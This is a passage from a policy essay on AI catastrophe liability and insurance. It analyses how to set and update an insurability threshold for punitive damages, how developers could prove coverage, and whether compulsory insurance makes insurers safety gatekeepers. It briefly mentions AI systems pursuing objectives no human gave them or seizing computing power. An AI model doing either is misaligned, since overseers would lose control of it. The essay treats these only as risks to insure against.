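Weil has described the threshold in two ways. His $100 billion example counts only insurance. In the essay that contains the clinical trial, he defines practically compensable harms as those small enough to pay for without bankrupting the liable party, so the developer's own funds count too. In the same essay, he would let developers insure themselves if their investors supplied enough extra capital. The second definition fits the scheme's purpose better, because victims do not care whether their money comes from an insurer or from the developer.

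Setting the threshold requires care about which funds count. A threshold equal to Anthropic's $237 billion would not account for the cloud suppliers that could claim much of the money in a bankruptcy, and one based on the company's market value would be even worse.

### One accident, one year or one shared cause

If a developer's cover has an aggregate limit for the year, the court should compare the threshold with the year's total losses. Suppose the limit and the threshold are both $10 billion, and the developer causes two unrelated accidents that cost $8 billion each. Neither accident exceeds the threshold, but the insurers pay only $10 billion of the $16 billion.

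The law also has to define what counts as a single accident. Suppose a fault in one model costs 10,000 hospitals $5 million each over several months. The total loss is $50 billion, well above a $10 billion threshold, but no hospital's loss would come close to the threshold if a court treated each as a separate accident. Grouping losses by their cause is better, because the losses from a single fault can together use up both the developer's insurance cover and its cash.

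Several developers can also suffer losses from the same cause. Suppose five developers each hold $10 billion of cover, but the same reinsurers back all of it and can pay only $20 billion for any one cause. A flaw in software that all five use then costs each of them $8 billion. Each loss is below that developer's threshold, but half of the $40 billion total goes unpaid. For a cause that could affect all five, each developer effectively has only $4 billion of cover.

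Joint liability, which would make developers pay each other's debts, would raise the amount that victims could collect, but the increase would be limited. In a reply to a reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil estimates that it would raise the largest compensable harm by less than a factor of ten, so a maximum of $10 billion would rise to less than $100 billion.

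Friedman's proposal for shared liability needs a threshold too. In Lawfare, he proposes setting it at the responsible company's ability to pay "or some other predetermined threshold". Ability to pay avoids two problems with a fixed threshold. If the threshold were $10 billion, the rivals of a developer with $100 billion would pay for harm it could have paid for itself. If a developer had $1 billion, nobody would pay for the next $9 billion of harm.

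### One threshold for everyone or one for each developer

When each developer has the right threshold, every developer expects to pay the same total in damages for the same system. In the illustration, a developer that can pay $10 billion expects to pay $31 million in compensation and $189 million in punitive damages. One that can pay $100 billion expects to pay $80 million in compensation and $140 million in punitive damages. Both totals are $220 million. With a uniform threshold of $10 billion, the richer developer's expected total rises to $269 million.

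A uniform threshold would therefore penalise a developer for being able to compensate its victims. If the developer bought more insurance or kept more cash, it would expect to pay more compensation, but its punitive damages would stay the same. It might respond by buying less insurance or keeping less cash.

However, a uniform figure is cheaper to administer and harder to manipulate, because nobody has to examine each developer's accounts and a company cannot change its threshold by moving cash between subsidiaries. Weil's plan keeps some of this simplicity by giving every developer the same low figure and examining only those that ask for a higher one.

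Congress allowed the government to insure aircraft manufacturers against losses from war or terrorism above $50 million or the amount of available primary insurance, whichever was greater (US Code, 2011 edition; GPO, 2011). An AI statute could similarly set the threshold at $10 billion or the amount the developer has proved it can pay, whichever is greater. This threshold would be too high for small developers, but lowering it would achieve little because they could not pay the extra punitive damages, and compulsory insurance would do more for their victims.

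### A figure that changes

A fixed threshold would soon go out of date. At 3% inflation, $10 billion would be worth about $7.4 billion in today's money after ten years, and inflation has already cut the real value of the cap on terrorism insurance by more than 40%. AI developers' finances change much faster than prices do. A $20 billion liability that might have bankrupted Anthropic in 2025 was well within its means by late 2026.

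The threshold would sometimes have to fall as well as rise. After a large AI disaster, insurers might withdraw cover, as they did after the September 2001 attacks, and developers might lose much of their own money. If the threshold could only rise, it would then exceed the money still available to compensate victims.

If the threshold can change, the court needs to know which date's figure to use. Weil dates the uninsurable risk to the system's training or release, and the threshold should come from the same date. Suppose the threshold was $100 billion when a developer released the system in the illustration and had fallen to $10 billion by the trial. Using the later figure would add $49 million of expected harm to the calculation, although the developer could not have known that figure when it decided to release the system. A developer that keeps a model on sale for years makes that decision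 repeatedly, so it would be reasonable to apply each year's figure to harm from continued use.

### Who could set it

Courts could in principle set the threshold without a new statute, but their figures would be hard to predict. Suppose two juries heard the same case about the $2 billion accident. A jury that chose a $10 billion threshold would award $18.9 billion in punitive damages, and one that chose $1 trillion would award about $1.7 billion. Weil told AXRP that judges can overturn a jury's finding if no reasonable jury could have reached it. But experts could defend figures from $10 billion to $1 trillion, so a judge would struggle to call either jury unreasonable.

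Courts decide cases only as they arise. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil notes that they cannot credibly announce a policy in advance, and that if AI improves very suddenly, early cases may come too late to influence developers. A legislature can publish the rule before anyone gets hurt and, unlike a court, can require developers to carry insurance. But legislatures are slow to revise figures, and Weil says many of the state legislators he has spoken to are afraid to oppose the technology lobby. If each state chose its own threshold, the same release would also cost a developer a different amount in each one.

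A regulator could revise the figure more often, and the law on rocket launches offers a model. According to PolicyRisk's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, as of April 2026 a company that wants a launch licence must buy insurance for the largest probable loss or prove that it can pay. Under eCFR's *Determination of maximum probable loss*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the amount. For harm to the public, the law caps it at $500 million per launch, or at the most cover that the world market offers at a reasonable cost if that is less. The FAA can therefore adjust the amount for each launch, but only Congress can raise the $500 million cap, which was the same in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).

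In the AXRP interview, Weil suggested that before a developer releases a model, a regulator should estimate the worst harm it could do and require that much cover. No insurer could supply that much cover for a model that might help start a pandemic. The regulator would then have to forbid the release or accept a lower amount, which could serve as the insurability threshold.

This task is mostly financial, so Weil's doubt that regulators can keep up with developers on safety applies less to it. An agency that supervises insurers already knows how to read policies, check reserves and ask reinsurers how much they have promised to whom. It would still need oversight. The FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021) quotes a recommendation from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO advised the FAA to reassess its method periodically, including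 whether its assumptions are reasonable, and to consider using outside experts.

The most workable arrangement would divide the job among the legislature, an insurance regulator and juries. The legislature would define whose money counts toward the threshold, group losses by cause and set the starting figure at about $10 billion. The regulator would update that figure each year and decide developers' requests for a higher one. Juries would then estimate the risk of losses above the threshold, which the developer would have known when it released the system.

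## How a developer could prove that it can cover more

Weil has only sketched how a developer would raise its threshold. He told AXRP that the developer would have to show it could insure for more, but he did not say who would check the policy or what it would have to cover. Someone has to check it because a developer gains by looking better insured than it is. A higher threshold can lower its punitive damages after a small accident, and no one would learn whether the policy pays out for a disaster until one happened.

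### Applying for a higher threshold

Nobody seems to have turned Weil's sketch into a procedure. The table gives one possible version. It assumes that the legislature has set a starting threshold of $10 billion and put an insurance regulator in charge.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who applies? | The company that releases the model, with any parent whose money it wants to count |
| When? | Before release, and every year while the model is in use |
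| What does it file? | Complete policies, reinsurance contracts, audited accounts and a record of claims already paid |
| Who checks? | The regulator, helped by an actuary whom the developer pays but does not choose |
| What must it prove? | How much money would reach victims after each disaster on a published list |
| How long does the result last? | One year, or until the cover changes |
| What if cover lapses? | The threshold returns to $10 billion for harm from later use |

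A policy could pay $100 billion for one disaster on the list, such as a power grid failure, and nothing for another, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus. The developer's threshold would then be $100 billion for grid failures and $10 billion for pandemics. Having two thresholds would complicate a trial, but a single threshold would be wrong for one of the disasters.

Without a rule on lapses, a developer could buy cover the week before a release and cancel it the week after. Insurers would therefore have to warn the regulator before cancelling. If cover lapsed, a developer that sells access to its model could withdraw it, but a developer that had published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) could not. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the model bill on strict liability, a developer that published weights would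 be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Such a developer should therefore have to prove five years of cover before the release, although most liability policies last only one year.

### What a policy must cover

A policy is no help in a disaster it excludes, and exclusions can be hard to spot. Bloomberg Law points out that insurers have no standard definition of AI. One form covers systems that use "human-defined objectives" to make predictions or decisions. An insurer might argue that this wording does not cover a system that pursued an objective no human had given it, which is one of the accidents researchers fear most. Older exclusions for cyber incidents or professional services could also defeat a claim without mentioning AI. A policy may also cover the model a developer has today but not the more capable one it releases six months later.

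The regulator could require each insurer to confirm in writing that it would pay for each disaster on the list, and hold the insurer to that answer afterwards. This would be simpler than trying to predict how a court would read dozens of policies.

The limit needs the same care. A policy that pays up to $100 billion a year but no more than $20 billion for any one event supports a threshold of $20 billion. If the policy has no lower limit per event, but the insurers have already paid $15 billion that year for copyright and chatbot claims, only $85 billion remains. According to the memo *LawAI Research Notes I*, some policies also pay the customer's lawyers out of the same limit. After a disaster with many thousands of plaintiffs, legal fees could use up much of it. The safest rule would count only limits that the insurer reserves for catastrophes, with legal costs paid in addition.

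The insurers must also survive the disaster. Trout would accept only insurers rated about A or better by AM Best, which assesses insurers' financial strength. That is a sensible minimum, but a rating describes only an insurer's general condition. A $100 billion claim would equal about 14% of the capital of all the world's reinsurers, and it might arrive while their investments were losing value. Ordinary solvency rules can also miss very rare disasters. The regulator would therefore have to assume that the disaster had happened, add what the same insurers would owe their other customers, and calculate how much capital they would have left. If an insurer sold a $90 billion layer and passed $85 billion of it to reinsurers, the regulator would need to examine the reinsurers most closely.

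Finally, the cover has to last until victims claim. Some liability policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, whenever the victim sues. Claims-made policies cover only claims made during the year. The Future of Life Institute would give victims six years to sue from when they discovered their injury or should have. Weights published in January 2027 could cause harm in December 2031, and even victims who noticed at once could sue until December 2037. If the developer bought either kind of policy for 2027 and never renewed it, the policy would not pay for that harm.

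The same bill contains another, probably unintended, obstacle. To stop developers from passing their liability to customers, it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for liability under the bill. Liability insurance policies are contracts of this kind. A court would probably exempt them, since the problem described in the bill's findings is contracts with business customers, but a legislature that wanted developers to insure should still write in an exception for insurance.

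### Captives, guarantees and other substitutes

A developer might, for instance, offer to insure itself through a captive instead of buying an ordinary policy. Trout would not let a developer satisfy an insurance mandate with a pure captive, which insures only its parent company, mainly because it would not be independent. A captive would be unlikely to restrain its parent when it was competing for customers, or to challenge founders who thought a disaster impossible. It would also have little reason to pay for safety research that helped competitors too. An ordinary insurer that took on too much risk could lose its rating and then its customers, but a pure captive has no outside customers. Trout also expects captives to favour the richest companies, leaving smaller developers to pay exorbitant premiums or go without cover.

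These are good reasons to doubt that a captive would make its parent more careful, but the threshold test is only about whether victims would get paid. A captive that held $90 billion in government bonds, beyond the reach of the parent's other creditors, would pass. A captive that had lent the $90 billion back to its parent would fail, because the parent might be unable to repay the loan just when victims made their claims. The law could therefore count a well-funded captive toward a higher threshold while refusing to accept it as compulsory cover.

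A guarantee from a parent company helps when the developer is a small part of a rich group, since a court would normally hold only the developer liable. The regulator would have to exclude the AI business when it values the parent's assets, because a disaster might make that business worthless. It would also need to check that the parent had not promised the same money to somebody else.

With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay on demand and then claims the money back from the developer, so the bank rather than the victims bears the risk that the developer goes bankrupt. With a one-year letter, the regulator would need the right to draw the full amount if the bank refused to renew it. Banks would probably demand collateral, and a single bank is unlikely to promise $90 billion for one customer.

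There is very little risk that a catastrophe bond will be unable to pay, because a separate entity already holds the investors' money. Reti and Weil suggest in AI Frontiers that regulators could require developers to maintain a minimum amount of bond cover to hold a licence. Whether a bond should count toward the threshold depends on its trigger, because a bond that pays when a system seizes computing power doesn't show that the developer could cover the harm from a pandemic.

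Membership of a mutual should count for the money the mutual holds and for pledges that members could still honour after the disaster. If five developers each paid in $1 billion and pledged another $19 billion, the mutual would have $5 billion in hand and $95 billion in pledges. Each developer might want to count the full $100 billion, which could work for an accident at one of them but not for a flaw in software they all used. Members could also harm a competitor by refusing to admit it to the mutual. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that American law shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but does not allow a mutual to exclude AI companies arbitrarily.

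Friedman's shared residual liability, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes it, applies to losses beyond what one firm can pay. Counting other developers' money as part of what that firm can pay would be circular, so their money should not raise the threshold.

### Whether a developer would volunteer

In the example with four possible accidents, raising the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion cuts the developer's expected punitive damages by about $49 million if the court counts only the part of each harm above the threshold.

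A developer that already has $10 billion of cover needs a $90 billion layer on top of it to pass with insurance alone. The layer would pay $40 billion after the $50 billion accident, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance, and all $90 billion after either of the larger ones. Its expected loss is also about $49 million, because it covers exactly the harm that the higher threshold removes from the punitive damages.

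An insurer has to charge more than the expected loss, so the premium will normally exceed the saving. If investors wanted five to seven times the expected loss, as Reti and Weil assume for catastrophe bonds, the layer would cost $245 million to $344 million a year. At the prices that insurers mentioned to Trout, it would cost at least $5.4 billion. (These comparisons treat the illustration's probabilities as yearly.)

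A developer with $100 billion of its own would gain more from the layer, because the insurers would also pay compensation that it would otherwise pay itself. The layer would be worth $98 million a year to that developer, still far less than it is likely to cost. Such a developer would do better to prove that it has the money than to buy the layer.

Even that could be expensive if the law demanded very strong proof. Suppose the developer had to lock $90 billion in a trust for victims and earned half a percentage point less there than elsewhere. It would give up $450 million a year to save $49 million. A cheaper rule would let the developer keep the money, report its cash every quarter, and put disaster victims ahead of its other creditors. The developer could still spend the money between reports, so this proof is weaker, but more developers would offer it.

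Some developers might still buy the layer to avoid bankruptcy. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of cover and $15 billion of its own money, in a state where insurers may not pay punitive damages. With the low threshold, the $2 billion accident brings punitive damages of $18.9 billion, which the developer cannot pay. With the higher threshold, they fall to about $4 billion, because the $50 billion accident now counts as compensable and accounts for most of the total. If the business is worth $50 billion to its owners, and they could not raise more money in time, the layer removes a 1% chance of losing the business and $11 billion in cash. Removing that risk is worth about $610 million a year, which would justify the catastrophe-bond price but not a price of $5.4 billion.

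A developer might also buy if it expected juries to see much more danger than insurers did. If juries put the chances of the three larger accidents ten times higher, the saving would rise to about $490 million. A large policy can also attract customers. Trout thinks the wish to reassure wary business customers is driving the growth of AI insurance startups. *LawAI Research Notes I* warns that companies can market a policy as if it were evidence of safety. Developers could misuse a $100 billion threshold in the same way, although meeting it would show only that they could pay.

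A developer whose system caused no small accidents that served as warnings would have good reason not to apply for a higher threshold, even though raising it would make the law work better for that system. If the illustration had no $2 billion accident, then with a $10 billion threshold no accident would be small enough for a court to add punitive damages, and the developer would expect to pay none. With a $100 billion threshold, a court could add punitive damages after the $50 billion accident, and they would come to about $140 billion.

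### Compulsory cover

A voluntary test will mostly attract developers that already have the money. A legislature could require the others to buy cover. Weil and colleagues suggest that policymakers might require developers to carry insurance, or otherwise show that they can pay damages, in proportion to the harm their systems could cause.

The required amount would then rise with a model's abilities. A legislature might require $1 billion by default, $10 billion if tests showed that the model could attack infrastructure without human help, and $100 billion if it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A developer whose model was close to one of these thresholds would benefit if the tests missed an ability, so it should not run the tests itself. Nobody can buy anywhere near $100 billion of insurance, so the highest requirement would in effect ban the models it applied to. Trout calls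 stopping AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory".

If the requirement also applied to smaller developers, Trout would consider scaling it with their activity so that they could afford it. Scaling makes sense for ordinary accidents, which become more common as more people use a model, but it works poorly for pandemics. A single customer is enough to cause a pandemic, and a small developer's model could help that customer as much as a rich competitor's could.

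Trout contrasts two kinds of mandate.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | The few developers with the most advanced models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure failure or systemic failures of AI agents |
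| Acceptable insurers | Any, including captives | Highly rated insurers, no pure captives |
| Likely supply | Several insurers compete | Ordinary insurers mostly stay out |

He expects little from the broad version. Insurers would compete for customers and claims data, keep prices low, and wait to see what went wrong. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it, and the largest developers would use captives. Insurers would probably remove AI from their ordinary policies and sell AI cover separately, so customers would at least know what they were covered for.

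The narrow version of the mandate would force someone, probably a mutual or a compulsory pool of insurers, to price the catastrophes. But the required $2 billion is only a fifth of a $10 billion threshold, so a developer that met the mandate would not have proved that it could cover even that starting figure. For a company with Anthropic's $237 billion, the policy would add less than 1% to the money available. The case for the mandate depends almost entirely on whether the insurer would make the developer more careful.

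I found no law or bill from 2025 or 2026 that requires such cover, though legislatures have considered so many AI bills that one may exist. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would create strict liability but would not require developers to buy insurance or prove that they can pay. California's SB 53 relies on reporting and limits penalties to $1 million, even for major incidents, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had won little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

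Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, goes in the opposite direction. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to cause a disaster that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer with that protection would have little reason to insure against such a disaster. Making insurance compulsory would not solve this, since a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Comments on California's plans for governing AI, which LawAI published in 2025 as their authors' views and not its own, similarly argued that insurance would probably not work without liability.

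### Insurers as gatekeepers

Supporters of compulsory cover hope that insurers will be more cautious than developers. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk, because they hesitate least. Insurers tend to charge extra for uncertainty. A premium would make such a developer pay now for a risk that it underestimates.

Cyber insurance is the main evidence against this hope. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, expecting insurers to find out which precautions worked and reward customers for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers instead relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login,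 and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so better security often earned no discount.

Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, after which they doubled or tripled many premiums. More careful inspection might have helped, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers feared losing customers to competitors that asked fewer questions. After a breach, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case plaintiffs obtained the record. Insurers thus reduced what their customers owed without making the next breach less likely.

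Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring a few controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' worries with making that control standard. The two accounts are compatible because insurers can spread a simple precaution once everyone knows it works, but struggle to judge how well a customer has carried it out. For the most advanced AI, nobody yet knows of a precaution as simple and reliable as a second login step.

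Trout also argues that crude premiums would do some good. If a developer's premium were 1% of its revenue, doubling its sales would double the premium, which would discourage reckless growth. But adding a safeguard would not lower the premium, and revenue is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a developer's most dangerous model may be one that it uses only internally and that has earned no revenue.

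Trout largely accepts the criticism about hidden evidence. He favours strict liability partly because insurers would then have no negligence to conceal. Weil's punitive damages would bring the problem back, because they depend on how large the risk should have looked before the release. An insurer that covered them would want as little as possible on record about that risk.

The evidence from cyber insurance is strongest against a broad mandate, which would create a similar market of many customers, small policies and competing insurers. A narrow mandate would change some of those conditions. Each developer would pay a premium of at least $120 million a year, enough to fund a permanent team of engineers to test its models. If there were only one insurer, a developer could not avoid a strict inspection by switching to another.

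Nuclear power offers some support for this. Trout reports that serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, and he gives insurers part of the credit. But government inspectors worked in the same plants, so it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Many of the most vocal advocates for AI insurers also have a business interest in showing that insurers improve safety. Trout, Dattani and Kvist make this case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, and Dattani and Kvist founded the insurance startup that Trout works for.

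To find out whether an insurer was acting as a gatekeeper, a regulator could ask it what it would charge the same developer with and without a particular safeguard. If the price did not change, the policy might still prove that victims would get paid, but it would give the developer no reason to adopt the safeguard.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, tests and incident reports directly. Trout also supports transparency rules and shared incident data, because insurers need that information to set prices. The United States passed a broad law on reporting cyber incidents only in 2022, twenty years after California's first law on data breaches. A legislature could require reports of AI incidents now, without first deciding whether developers must insure.
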